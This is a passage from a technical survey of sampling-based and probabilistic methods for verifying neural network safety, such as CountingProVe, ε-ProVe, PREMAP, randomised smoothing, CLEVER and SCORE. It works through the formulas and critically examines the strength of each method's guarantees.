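The safe share is therefore between 62.5% and 75%. The undecided 12.5% consists of two small squares, each with the boundary of the safe set along a diagonal. Cutting such a square into quarters gives one safe square, one unsafe square and two undecided squares, again with the boundary along a diagonal. Each round of cutting halves the undecided area but doubles the number of undecided squares. After seven rounds, the undecided area is below 0.1%, spread over 256 squares. No finite number of boxes fits a slanted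 boundary exactly, so the count ends only because Marzari and colleagues treat inputs as discrete.

The number of undecided boxes grows much faster with more inputs. With d inputs, halving the undecided share multiplies their number by about 2^(d−1), which is 16 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. The exact counter took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and with five inputs it did not finish in 24 hours.

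### Following one random path

CountingProVe, an approximate method from the same paper, follows a single path through the cuts instead of exploring every box:

1. Try an exact count on the current box, and give up after a fraction of a second.
2. If the count did not finish, sample some violations in the box and cut at their median along one input, so that each side has about half of them.
3. Toss a fair coin to choose which side to keep, and return to step 1.

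When an exact count finishes after s cuts, the estimate of the overall violation rate is

2^(s − β) × (violation rate in the final box) × (final box's share of the domain)

Each violation survives s coin tosses with probability 2^(−s), so multiplying by 2^s makes the estimate correct on average. The algorithm then deliberately lowers the estimate by a factor of 2^β, so that it averages 2^(−β) times the true rate. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, so a single run overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The algorithm makes t runs and keeps the lowest estimate. This is too high only if every run was too high, which has probability at most 2^(−βt).

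Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, so this probability is at most 2^(−7), or 0.8%. Seven runs with β = 1 would give the same confidence but halve the estimate, while β = 0.02 lowers it by only 1.4%.

Poor cuts loosen the bound but don't invalidate it. In the worked example, a cut at x2 = 0 puts half of the violations on each side, and either side gives an estimate of 0.308, just below the true rate of 0.3125. A cut at x1 = 0 puts all the violations on the right. Runs that go right then give 0.616 and runs that go left give 0, so the lowest of 350 estimates is almost certainly 0, which is a vacuous bound.

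To get an upper bound, the algorithm counts safe inputs the same way and subtracts the result from 1. The paper gives the resulting interval a confidence of at least 99%. But each end can be wrong with probability up to 0.8%, so the argument supports only 98.4% confidence that both ends are correct.

| Network | Exact violation rate | Exact time | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
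| 2 inputs | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| 2 inputs | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13–57.5% | 34 min |
| 2 inputs | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21–69.1% | 45 min |
| 5 inputs | unknown | over 24 h | 48.59–52.22% | 124 min |
| 10 inputs | unknown | over 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | unknown | over 24 h | 0.45–5.01% | 246 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | unknown | over 24 h | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

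The intervals contain the exact rate wherever it is known, but they are about three percentage points wide, which is too wide to rank the ACAS Xu networks. The intervals for the five networks in the main results all include the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so any of the five could be the safest.

Uniform sampling is much faster and more precise than CountingProVe here. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports a violation rate of 0.75% for ACAS Xu 2.1, estimated from one million samples in 0.6 seconds. By Hoeffding's inequality, this is within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate at 99% confidence. CountingProVe took four hours to produce an interval 4.6 points wide, and its guarantee is also only probabilistic. It is also unreliable when violations are rare. If sampling finds none, it cuts the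 input space arbitrarily, and a single run that ends in a box without violations then reduces the lower bound to zero.

### Sampled output limits in ε-ProVe

The enumeration paper's main contribution is ε-ProVe, which maps the safe inputs as well as measuring their share. Like the exact counter, it cuts the domain into boxes, but it uses samples instead of the verifier. In each box it runs the network on n random inputs and records the lowest and highest outputs. If both are on the safe side of the limit, it labels the box safe, and if both are on the unsafe side, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half. It discards any box that is still mixed at the smallest permitted size.

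The sampled range always lies inside the true range, whereas a relaxation's range contains it. A "safe" label from ε-ProVe can therefore be wrong, but a formula published by Samuel Wilks in 1942 limits how wrong. Consider the 0.5% of a box where the outputs are highest. The sampled maximum can be lower than all of these outputs only if every sample misses that part of the box, which has probability 0.995^n. In general, at least a fraction R of the box has outputs no higher than the sampled maximum, with confidence

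α = 1 − R^n

Solving for n gives ln(1 − α)/ln R. For R = 0.995 and α = 0.99, this is 918.7, so 919 samples give 99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the box produces outputs above the observed maximum. This is the zero-failure bound again, with a failure defined as an output above that maximum.

With 919 samples, a box labelled safe is not a certified region, because up to 0.5% of it may consist of violations, and these can all be in one place. For example, the centred square of half-width 0.501 in the worked example extends slightly past the exact limit of 1/2, so a strip along its right-hand side, 0.1% of its area, consists of violations. All 919 samples miss this strip with probability 0.999^919, or about 40%. The label "safe" would then be correct by the standard of ε-ProVe, although a complete verifier would reject the square.

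One run labels many boxes, so each label needs a smaller chance of error than the run as a whole. Marzari and colleagues use 3,500 samples per box, which they calculate is enough for 99.9% confidence in up to 10,000 labels at once. Strictly, the total should include boxes that the algorithm tests and then cuts, because any of them could have passed by luck. But 3,500 samples are enough for about 40,000 tests at the same confidence, so leaving out those boxes probably makes no difference to their results.

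| Network | Safe share, ε-ProVe | Time | Reference safe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
| 2 inputs | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact) | 196 min |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (sampled) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (sampled) | 0.6 s |

Violations inside "safe" boxes make the estimated safe share too high, while discarding mixed boxes makes it too low. In these results, discarding mixed boxes had the larger effect.

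A theorem in the paper limits the loss from discarding. Suppose boxes can fill the safe set exactly, and every side of these boxes is at least k times the smallest permitted side. Then ε-ProVe finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the safe set. For k = 10 this is 64% with two inputs, 33% with five and less than 1% with 22. The theorem also requires the smallest permitted box to take up more than 1 − R of the domain, which is 0.5% here. The experiments allow up to 18 cuts, which can shrink a box to about 0.0004% of the domain, so the theorem does not guarantee the good coverage in the table.

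### Polytopes with proven contents

A map requires proofs if its safe part must contain no violations. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds such a map from polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. The map is meant to cover the *preimage* of the safe outputs, which is the set of all inputs that lead to a safe output.

CROWN's linear bounds define the polytopes. On the full square of the worked example, CROWN gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so every input with x1 + 2 ≤ 1 is safe. Only the left edge meets this condition, and it has no area. CROWN also gives y ≥ 2·x1, so every input with x1 > 1/2 is unsafe. The safe set therefore contains the left edge and lies within the part where x1 ≤ 1/2, which is 75% of the square.

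Splitting improves this quickly. Above a cut at x2 = 0, the upper bound becomes (3·x1 + x2 + 4)/3, which proves safety wherever 3·x1 + x2 ≤ −1. Together with its mirror image below the cut, this inner polytope covers 25% of the square. PREMAP can also split on ReLUs instead of inputs. Splitting on both ReLUs in the example divides the square into four quarters, and the network is linear within each. The bounds are exact there, so the inner polytopes form the true hexagon, which boxes can only approximate.

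To decide which piece to split, PREMAP draws random inputs in each piece and counts those that are safe but lie outside the inner polytope. It splits the piece where these inputs account for the most volume. It also adjusts the slopes of CROWN's lines to enlarge the polytope, whereas a verifier adjusts them to improve the worst case. If a polytope is empty, small adjustments usually leave it empty, so its volume doesn't show which adjustments help. PREMAP therefore replaces the volume with a smooth score that also rises when sampled inputs come closer to meeting the bounds.

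Sampling errors can lead to poor splits or slopes, but CROWN's bounds guarantee that the inner polytopes contain no violations and that the outer polytopes together contain every safe input. The coverage figures are estimates because they divide the volume of the polytopes by the volume of the true preimage, which Zhang and colleagues estimate from samples.

| Task | Exact method | PREMAP, inner polytopes | Estimated coverage |
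|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parking | 13 polytopes, 3,175 s | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s | 94.5% |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 131 polytopes, 6,363 s | 15 polytopes, 10.8 s | 90.8% |

The difference between proof and estimate matters most when the claim is about volume, such as "at least 90% of this region is safe". Zhang and colleagues describe their procedure for checking such claims as sound. Soundness requires exact volumes or proven lower bounds on them, and computing a polytope's exact volume is slow. Their pseudocode compares an estimated volume with the target after each refinement. If the estimate comes from samples, the claim holds only with some level of confidence, and stopping as soon as an estimate reaches the target makes the final estimate more likely to be too high. In two of the three tests, the reported share was 90.0% for a target of 90%, which leaves almost no room for error.

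In another test, the region contained all images made by changing each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to 0.04. α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that covered 100% of the region, up to sampling error. This is strong evidence that violations are rare, but proving that there are none would require showing that the polytopes leave no gap.

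### Guaranteed limits on a probability

The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, so boxes avoid this difficulty. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses boxes to find lower and upper limits on the probability that a network behaves safely, and these limits need no confidence level.

The lower limit starts at 0 and the upper limit at 1. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of undecided boxes, favouring those with high probability, and bounds the network's output on each with a relaxation such as IBP or CROWN. It adds the probability of every box it proves safe to the lower limit, subtracts the probability of every box it proves unsafe from the upper limit, and cuts the rest into smaller boxes. The true probability is always between the limits, so a developer can stop at any time. In the worked example,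 the boxes in the exact counter's table give limits of 62.5% and 75%, although a relaxation may need extra cuts to prove some of them safe or unsafe.

The algorithm can weight each box by its probability under many non-uniform distributions, but not under a normal distribution with correlated inputs. The analysis also ignores rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

The algorithm can combine limits on several probabilities. For example, one fairness rule requires a disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times an advantaged group's. If the algorithm proves that the first rate is between 0.40 and 0.42 and the second is between 0.48 and 0.50, then the ratio is at least 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, so the rule holds even though neither rate is known exactly.

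Boetius and colleagues' method solved an ACAS Xu robustness study in 18 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. It also took less than 10 seconds on problems that FairSquare, an earlier fairness verifier, could not solve in 15 minutes.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to Gaussian inputs, including correlated ones. A *probabilistic hull* is a box aligned with the axes of the Gaussian distribution, so its probability has a simple formula. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so the search starts from a box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability.

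The method also chooses its cuts more carefully, by sampling inputs, keeping mostly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fitting a regression tree that divides the region along the apparent boundary. CROWN then tries to prove each resulting hull safe or unsafe, so a misleading sample can lead to poor cuts but not to a false proof.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, which tracks sets of inputs through a ReLU network, on nine ACAS Xu networks. Four of them are shown here:

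| ACAS Xu network | Safe probability, hulls | Time | Safe probability, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 98.47–100% | 47 s | 93.37–99.72% | 316 s |
| 2-9 | 95.40–99.99% | 249 s | 87.96–99.97% | 747 s |
| 3-7 | 92.36–99.99% | 386 s | 91.16–99.77% | 465 s |
| 5-3 | 97.34–100% | 81 s | 95.40–100% | 145 s |

The hulls gave a narrower interval in less time on all nine networks, but ProbStar had the better upper limit on eight. On network 1-6, for example, only ProbStar showed that the unsafe probability was above zero. If both tools are sound, a developer can combine their results to conclude that the safe probability is between 98.47% and 99.72%.

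A branch-and-bound baseline ran out of time on all nine networks, even with two hours for each. This baseline cut each box's longest side in half, so the result may not apply to the 2024 tool, which has better rules for selecting and cutting boxes. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on network 1-6 by trying 250 combinations, so their method probably ran faster on that network than it would on a new one.

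On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the intervals were between 8 and 65 percentage points wide. ProbStar's were wider, at 36 to 83 points. An interval 65 points wide is almost uninformative, and a few thousand ordinary samples would give a much narrower one at 99% confidence. The guarantee is worth that loss of precision only if the interval is still narrow enough to show whether the safe share is acceptable.

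### Tiny sets and nested sampling

Uniform sampling works well with many inputs but poorly for tiny sets. If a set covers a share q of the domain, the relative standard error of an estimate from n samples is about 1/√(qn). Reducing this to 10% takes 100/q samples, or 100 million for a set covering one millionth of the domain.

Such sets are common when there are many inputs. A ball that touches every side of a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten, and about one part in 40 million in twenty. A certified region can therefore span the full range of every input and still be too small for uniform sampling to find.

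Nested-set estimation, also called multilevel splitting, breaks the problem into easier steps. It places the tiny set inside a series of larger ones and estimates what share of each set the next one takes up. The product of these shares is the answer. To estimate how often the output of the worked example exceeds 1.999, we could use these levels:

| Set | Share of the input square | Share of the previous set |
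|---|---|---|
| y > 1 | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| y > 1.9 | 2.56% | 8.2% |
| y > 1.99 | 0.251% | 9.8% |
| y > 1.999 | 0.0250% | 10.0% |

With 4,000 uniform samples, we expect one to land in the smallest set, and there is a 37% chance that none will. If we instead draw 1,000 independent samples at each level, the standard error is about 18% of the true value. The advantage of sampling by level grows as the set shrinks. For a set that takes up one millionth of the domain, using six levels with shares of 1/10, we need about 32,000 samples in total for a standard error of 10%, compared with 100 million uniform samples.

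The difficult part is drawing samples from inside each level, because drawing from the whole square and discarding the misses would bring back the original problem. The usual method starts from samples that already reached the level and moves them in small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the level. Successive points are correlated, so the real error is larger than in these calculations.

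The random steps can also miss part of the set. If some violations are in a small pocket surrounded by inputs with low outputs, samples from the earlier levels don't indicate where it is, and the walk may never reach it. The estimated violation rate is then too low, and the error can't be detected from the samples. Convex sets have no separate pockets, and mathematicians have proved that suitable random walks estimate their volume accurately in polynomial time. This result applies to each of PREMAP's polytopes individually, but not to the safe set of a typical network.

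## What does a certificate based on samples guarantee?

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 random inputs from a box and finds no violation. By the zero-failure formula, the violation rate in the box is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. It is tempting to shorten this to "95% certified safe", but that phrase confuses three claims:

- No violation exists anywhere in the box. Samples alone can never prove this.
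- Violations are rare, making up less than 0.1% of the inputs under the distribution that supplied the samples.
- The procedure is rarely wrong. If the violation rate were 0.1% or more, 3,000 draws would all pass at most 5% of the time.

The 95% confidence level describes the tester's procedure, not this particular box. If the tester checks 1,000 boxes that each have a violation rate of exactly 0.1%, about 50 will pass by luck, and their certificates will falsely state that the rate is below 0.1%. The share of issued certificates that are true therefore depends on how many of the tested boxes really have a rate below 0.1%, which the tester usually doesn't know.

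Either of the other two claims can come with a stated confidence. "Violations are rare, with 95% confidence" needs only independent samples from a fixed distribution. "No violation exists, with 99% confidence" is a much stronger claim, because a violation could always lie between the samples. A method that supports it must either assume something about how the network behaves between samples or change the network.

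### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, change the network. They start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify an input x, g considers copies of x with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and returns the class that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c)

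A small change to x barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then g gives the same answer for every input within a straight-line distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. R is a *certified radius*, a distance within which the output is guaranteed not to change.

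To derive the formula, suppose f assigns the winning class to every input on one side of a flat boundary at distance d from x. A noisy copy of x stays on that side with probability Φ(d/σ), so p = Φ(d/σ) and d = σΦ⁻¹(p). An input on the boundary gets a tied vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given p, no other arrangement of the classes lets a shorter move tie the vote. The radius is therefore valid for any f, however large, and computing it doesn't require access to the weights.

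In the worked example, we call an input "safe" if y ≤ 1, and we apply the network's formula to the whole plane because noise can push inputs out of the square. At the origin with σ = 0.25, about 97.5% of the noisy copies are safe, which gives a certified radius of 0.49. This is only slightly less than the distance to the nearest unsafe input, which is 0.5.

For a real network, p has to be estimated. The procedure uses a small sample to guess the winning class, then a larger, fresh sample to compute a lower confidence limit on its probability, with a chosen error rate α. If the limit is not above 1/2, the procedure abstains. When all n fresh samples give the guessed class, the limit is α^(1/n). The table uses α = 0.001.

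| Unanimous samples | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Taking ten times as many samples increases the radius only slightly, because the normal distribution has thin tails. Doubling the radius from 3.81σ would take about 5 × 10^14 samples. More samples help even less if 1% of the copies get a different label. The radius is then 2.29σ with 100,000 samples and would be only 2.33σ with infinitely many.

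Raising σ increases the radius directly, but f must then classify noisier inputs, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images. They reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of length up to 0.5, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

These lengths are not comparable with the per-pixel limits used elsewhere in the verification literature, because changing each of d pixels by ε moves the image by ε√d. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, a radius of 3.81σ therefore covers changes of only 0.136σ to every pixel at once.

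### The smoothed classifier is not the original network

The guarantee applies to g, and f may behave differently. Suppose f is a network with two inputs that labels everything safe except a disc of radius σ/1,000 centred on x. The noise lands in this disc about once in two million draws, so 100,000 samples have a 95% chance of being unanimous. If they are, the procedure certifies the label "safe" within 3.81σ of x. The certificate is correct, because g does label all those inputs safe. But f labels x itself unsafe, so a developer who deploys f has no guarantee even at x.

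Conversely, f can label an input safe when g labels it unsafe. In the worked example, y is 0.9 at (0.45, 0.45), so f labels this input safe. But the input is close to a corner of the safe set, and with σ = 0.25 only 47% of its noisy copies are safe, so g labels it unsafe.

In either case, the certificate shows that g's label is stable, but not that it is correct. If f was right to label the disc unsafe, smoothing would have removed a correct warning.

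Nobody can run g exactly either, since that would take infinitely many noisy copies. A deployed system approximates g with a finite sample for each prediction, which multiplies the running time and adds a chance of abstaining or giving the wrong answer. The error rate α applies to each certificate separately, so someone who certifies 10,000 images with α = 0.001 should allow for about ten false certificates.

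### Inferring a maximum from sampled extremes

Another approach keeps the original network and tries to infer its worst case from the most extreme samples. If we draw 1,000 numbers uniformly at random between 0 and an unknown limit, and the largest are 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997, the limit is probably just above 0.999, because the gaps between them show how densely the draws fill the top of the range.

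*Extreme value theory* describes the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum converges, it converges to one of three families, of which only the Weibull family has a finite upper end. If a Weibull curve fits a set of sampled maxima, its upper end is an estimate of the true maximum.

The inference fails when rare inputs behave differently from the rest. If one draw in a million could reach 2, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no such draw, and the estimate would still be about 1.

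*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces CLEVER, which uses this theory to estimate the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one. CLEVER computes the network's gradient at random points around the input, in batches, and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits a Weibull curve to these maxima and uses the curve's upper end to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. As with other Lipschitz bounds, dividing the classifier's margin by the constant gives a safe distance, but if the estimate is too low, that distance can be too large.

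*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how this happens. *Gradient masking* means that a network's gradients are small or uninformative at most inputs, even though a small change to the input can still alter the output. It was already known to make attacks fail on networks that were not robust, and Goodfellow showed that it misleads CLEVER in the same way. He noted that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its result is not a guaranteed bound.

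For example, suppose a network's output is flat except on a steep ramp that takes up one ten-millionth of the sampled region. The chance that 500,000 random points all miss the ramp is 95%. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER's robustness estimate is as large as its settings allow, even though an attacker needs only to cross the ramp. The theorem behind the division still holds because the network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but CLEVER's estimate of that constant is too low.

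### Sampled limits inside a relaxation

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines sampling with CROWN. In deep networks, the limits that CROWN uses to draw its lines over each ReLU are often far too wide. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on up to 350,000 random inputs from the region and instead uses the smallest and largest values observed at each neuron as the limits.

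As in ε-ProVe, sampled limits err on the optimistic side, and Wilks' formula shows only that few inputs fall outside them. To cover every input, Marzari and colleagues widen each range by a margin from extreme value theory. For the lower limit, the margin is

(Y2 − Y1)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1)

Here Y1 and Y2 are the two lowest sampled values, p is the allowed error, and a describes how the samples thin out near the minimum. The sampling takes less than a second in total, and the rest of the verification continues as usual.

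In tests on ten images per network, PT-LiRPA certified per-pixel changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN did. Starting from newer verifiers such as α-CROWN, it certified changes 1.4 to 1.9 times as large as theirs. The table shows the effect of adding PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN on two sets of image problems from earlier verification competitions.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN solved | Time | With PT-LiRPA | Time |
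|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR bias field | 70 of 72 | 1,554 s | 72 of 72 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 18 of 24 | 1,430 s | 24 of 24 | 426 s |

All eight additional answers were "safe", and no exact verifier confirmed them. In the text, the sacrifice is 0.01% of confidence, but in the tables the confidence is at least 99%, which allows an error of up to 1%.

Even 99% confidence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Each neuron has two sampled limits, so all the limits for m neurons are right with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For a single layer of 1,024 neurons, 99% confidence requires p to be below 0.000005. But when Marzari and colleagues varied p on a network of this width, their bounds became looser than α-CROWN's once p fell below 0.005. At p = 0.005, the lower bound on the probability is about −9, which guarantees nothing. Branch and bound makes this worse because it samples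 new limits for every part of the region, and these must all be right too.

The margin formula also appears to be wrong as printed. Suppose the chance that a random input comes within t of the true minimum m₀ is proportional to t^a. Then the ratio (Y1 − m₀)/(Y2 − m₀), raised to the power a, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Solving for the margin gives an exponent of −1/a, but the paper has −a. This may be a misprint. If a is 2 and p is 0.01, the printed margin is too small 4% of the time instead of 1%.

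In the paper's small example, the sampled limits fall short of the true ones. One neuron computes 2·x1 + x2, with x1 at most 2 and x2 at most 3, so its true maximum is 7. The largest of 10,000 samples was 6.97, and adding the margin raised this only to 6.99. The network's output was also underestimated, at 18.83 with the margin included, when its true maximum is about 18.9. Marzari and colleagues point out the error in the output and give it as a reason to pass the sampled limits through a relaxation instead of using them directly. The relaxation gave an upper bound of 24.3 on the output, which is loose enough to cover small errors in the limits.

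The errors can be much larger with many inputs. If a neuron adds up 784 pixels and each can change by ε, its value can change by up to 784ε, but only if every pixel moves in the same direction. In random samples the changes mostly cancel, and the largest change in 350,000 samples is only about 75ε. The pattern of sampled extremes gives no sign that the true limit is ten times higher. IBP gives the exact limits for any neuron in the first hidden layer, so a sampled range narrower than IBP's is always an error there.

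Some evidence suggests that the final bounds are nevertheless often right. For one network and image, an exact solver could compute the true ranges of all ten outputs. PT-LiRPA's ranges contained all ten true ranges and were tighter than α-CROWN's. This result supports using the method to prioritise hard cases or to guess which properties are worth a longer proof attempt, but it only weakly supports a stated confidence of 99%.

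### SCORE and regions of attraction

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, apply extreme value theory to control systems. They want to certify a region of attraction V ≤ ρ, where V is a Lyapunov function whose rate of change, V̇, must be negative everywhere except at the resting point. A separate proof covers a small inner region, V ≤ ρ0, as in the method of Serry and colleagues. They must then show that the maximum of V̇ is below zero in the band between ρ0 and ρ.

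SCORE searches for high values of V̇ more actively than CLEVER searches for steep gradients:

1. It starts from many random states in the band and moves each one uphill on V̇, with random noise added at every step so that it can escape from minor peaks. A state that leaves the band returns to the nearest point inside.
2. It records the final value of V̇ for each state, divides these values into blocks and keeps the largest in each block.
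3. It fits an extreme value distribution to the block maxima and computes the upper end.
4. It repeats the fit on resampled copies of the maxima to get an upper confidence limit.

SCORE accepts the region if this limit is negative and the fitted curve passes a goodness-of-fit test. A single state with a positive V̇ is a counterexample, so bad regions often fail quickly. Bisection on ρ then finds the largest region that passes.

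The supporting theorem has two main assumptions. One is *mixing*, which means the random search has run long enough for its states to follow their theoretical long-run distribution. The other is that V̇ reaches its maximum at one isolated point or finitely many similar ones, which rules out plateaus and ridges.

Mixing is the harder assumption to check. If V̇ has a narrow positive peak that no search path reaches, all the block maxima come from lower peaks. The curve may fit them perfectly, and the confidence limit can be far below zero. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that passing the goodness-of-fit test does not prove mixing. They call the result a "conditional statistical certificate" unless a mixing bound has been derived for the particular problem. A confidence of 99.99% therefore holds only if the search found the highest peaks, and nobody has estimated the probability that it did.

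They measured tightness on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables and whose true region of attraction is known. They compared the result with that of sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y².

| Lyapunov function | Certification method | Share of true region certified |
|---|---|---|
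| From sum-of-squares | Sum-of-squares proof | 95% |
| From sum-of-squares | SCORE, 99% confidence | 83% |
| SCORE's own | SCORE, 99% confidence | 37% |

The choice of function explains the drop from 83% to 37%. The first two rows use the same function, so the 12-point difference between them must come from SCORE's statistical bound, though Zanotta and colleagues attribute the conservatism entirely to the choice of function. On this small system, the exact method certified more and also gave a proof.

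SCORE's advantage is scale. With ten minutes per task, the sum-of-squares method stopped at 20 state variables and the best of three neural-network methods stopped at 10, while SCORE accepted a region for a system with 500. But that system was linear. For a linear system of that size, an eigenvalue calculation quickly decides stability, and solving a set of linear equations quickly gives a valid Lyapunov function. The experiment therefore shows that SCORE can run on 500 variables, but not how reliable its answers are on large nonlinear systems, where they would be most useful.

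There is also more reason for caution as the number of variables grows, because the method has to extrapolate further beyond its samples. According to the paper's theorem, if V̇ falls away from an ordinary rounded peak in N dimensions, the fitted curve's shape parameter should be −2/N. The estimated maximum is the curve's location plus its scale divided by the parameter's absolute value. With two variables, the parameter is −1, so the estimated maximum is one scale unit above the location. With 500 variables, the parameter is −0.004 and the estimate is 250 units above the location. If the fit gives −0.006 instead, the estimate falls to 167 units above, which could change it from positive to negative.

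### The scenario approach

Some sampling methods give a confidence level that doesn't depend on mixing or on the shape of a peak. The *scenario approach* applies to optimisation problems with a constraint for every possible value of an uncertain quantity, such as the strength of a gust of wind. It draws M random values, solves the problem with only the constraints for those values, and bounds the probability that the solution violates the constraint for a new random value.

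As a simple example, suppose we draw M random points from any distribution on a plane and find the smallest upright rectangle that contains them. The next point drawn from that distribution falls outside the rectangle with probability at most 4/(M + 1). To see why, consider the smallest upright rectangle around all M + 1 points. Removing a point shrinks this rectangle only if no other point lies on one of its sides, which is true of at most four points. The last point is equally likely to be any of the M + 1, and it falls outside the rectangle of the others only if it is one of these four.

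The four arises because a rectangle has four adjustable sides. In general, a convex optimisation problem with m adjustable numbers has a solution that depends on at most m of its sampled constraints. A sufficient sample size is

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

With confidence 1 − δ, the solution then fails for a new value with probability at most ε. Such results are called *probably approximately correct* (PAC). "Probably" refers to δ, the chance that an unlucky sample makes this bound false, and "approximately" refers to ε, the probability of failure that the bound still allows.

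In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) use this to build a two-part certificate that a system stays safe forever under random disturbances. They assume that how the system moves and the limits of the disturbance are known, but the disturbance's distribution is not.

The first part is a set S that the system can never leave, whatever disturbance occurs within the limits. A sum-of-squares proof establishes this without disturbance samples. The second part is a polynomial h that should grow by at least a fixed factor at each step until the system reaches S. Because h is bounded, this growth would bring any state with a high enough value of h into S within some number of steps K. The optimiser chooses the coefficients of h so that the growth condition holds for all M sampled disturbances. A new disturbance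 then breaks the condition with probability at most ε, so the system reaches S safely with probability at least (1 − ε)^K and stays there.

In one example with two state variables, Wu and colleagues set ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001. The polynomial has degree 4, and therefore up to 15 coefficients, and the method adds one more adjustable number. The formula then requires 1,528 samples. The resulting certificate makes claims of different strengths about different starting states:

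| Starting state | Probability of staying safe forever | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| In S | 1 | not needed |
| Reaches S within 1 step | at least 0.97 | 99.9% |
| Reaches S within 5 steps | at least 0.86 | 99.9% |
| Reaches S within 15 steps | at least 0.63 | 99.9% |

Increasing the confidence takes few extra samples because δ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.001 to one in a million raises the required number of samples from 1,528 to 1,988, while reducing ε from 0.03 to 0.003 raises it to more than 15,000. Very high confidence therefore doesn't imply that violations are very rare.

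The certified region covered 86.9% of the safe set, compared with 10% for the method that allows for every possible disturbance. Part of this difference comes from the choice of example, in which the disturbance can be anywhere between −1 and 1 but has a standard deviation of only 0.07, so the worst case that limits the other method almost never occurs. The 86.9% also includes states with weak guarantees. Averaged over three runs, the certified region covered 85.6% of the safe set, but only 42.8% of the safe set had a guaranteed probability of at least 0.8. For about a ninth of the safe set, the guarantee was below 0.5.

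Wu and colleagues keep the certifying sample fresh by using a separate set of disturbances to fix the part of the optimisation that must be set in advance. The guarantee still requires future disturbances to be independent and to follow the same distribution as the samples. If a change in the weather alters that distribution, the probabilities outside S no longer hold, but the proof for S still holds as long as the disturbance stays within its limits.

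The formula above does not apply to a neural network, because training is not a convex problem. Even if it did, m would be the number of weights, so a network with 10,000 weights would need more than 660,000 samples for the same ε and δ. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) replaces m with the number of training examples that determine the trained network, in the sense that leaving out the others would not change the result. This number, called the *compression*, can be much smaller than the number of weights, but it is known only after training.

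Wu and colleagues bound the probability of failure for every starting state in the certified region. Rickard and colleagues sample whole trajectories from random starting states, so they bound the probability that the certificate fails on a new trajectory whose starting state is also random. If a system without disturbances always crashes from 1% of its starting states, a 3% bound of this second kind can be correct, but it offers no protection to a run that starts in one of those states.

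A tester could support that weaker claim without a certificate by running new random trajectories and, if all of them are safe, applying the zero-failure formula. The certificate adds a function over the state space, which Rickard and colleagues see as a first step towards designing controllers, but the guarantee still covers only typical trajectories.

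## Does a larger certified volume mean a better guarantee?

Many methods, including that of Wu and colleagues, report progress as a larger certified region. The region's volume can grow by hundreds of orders of magnitude while the protection against a worst-case change stays the same or gets worse, though volume is a natural measure of size and has advantages.

### The case for volume

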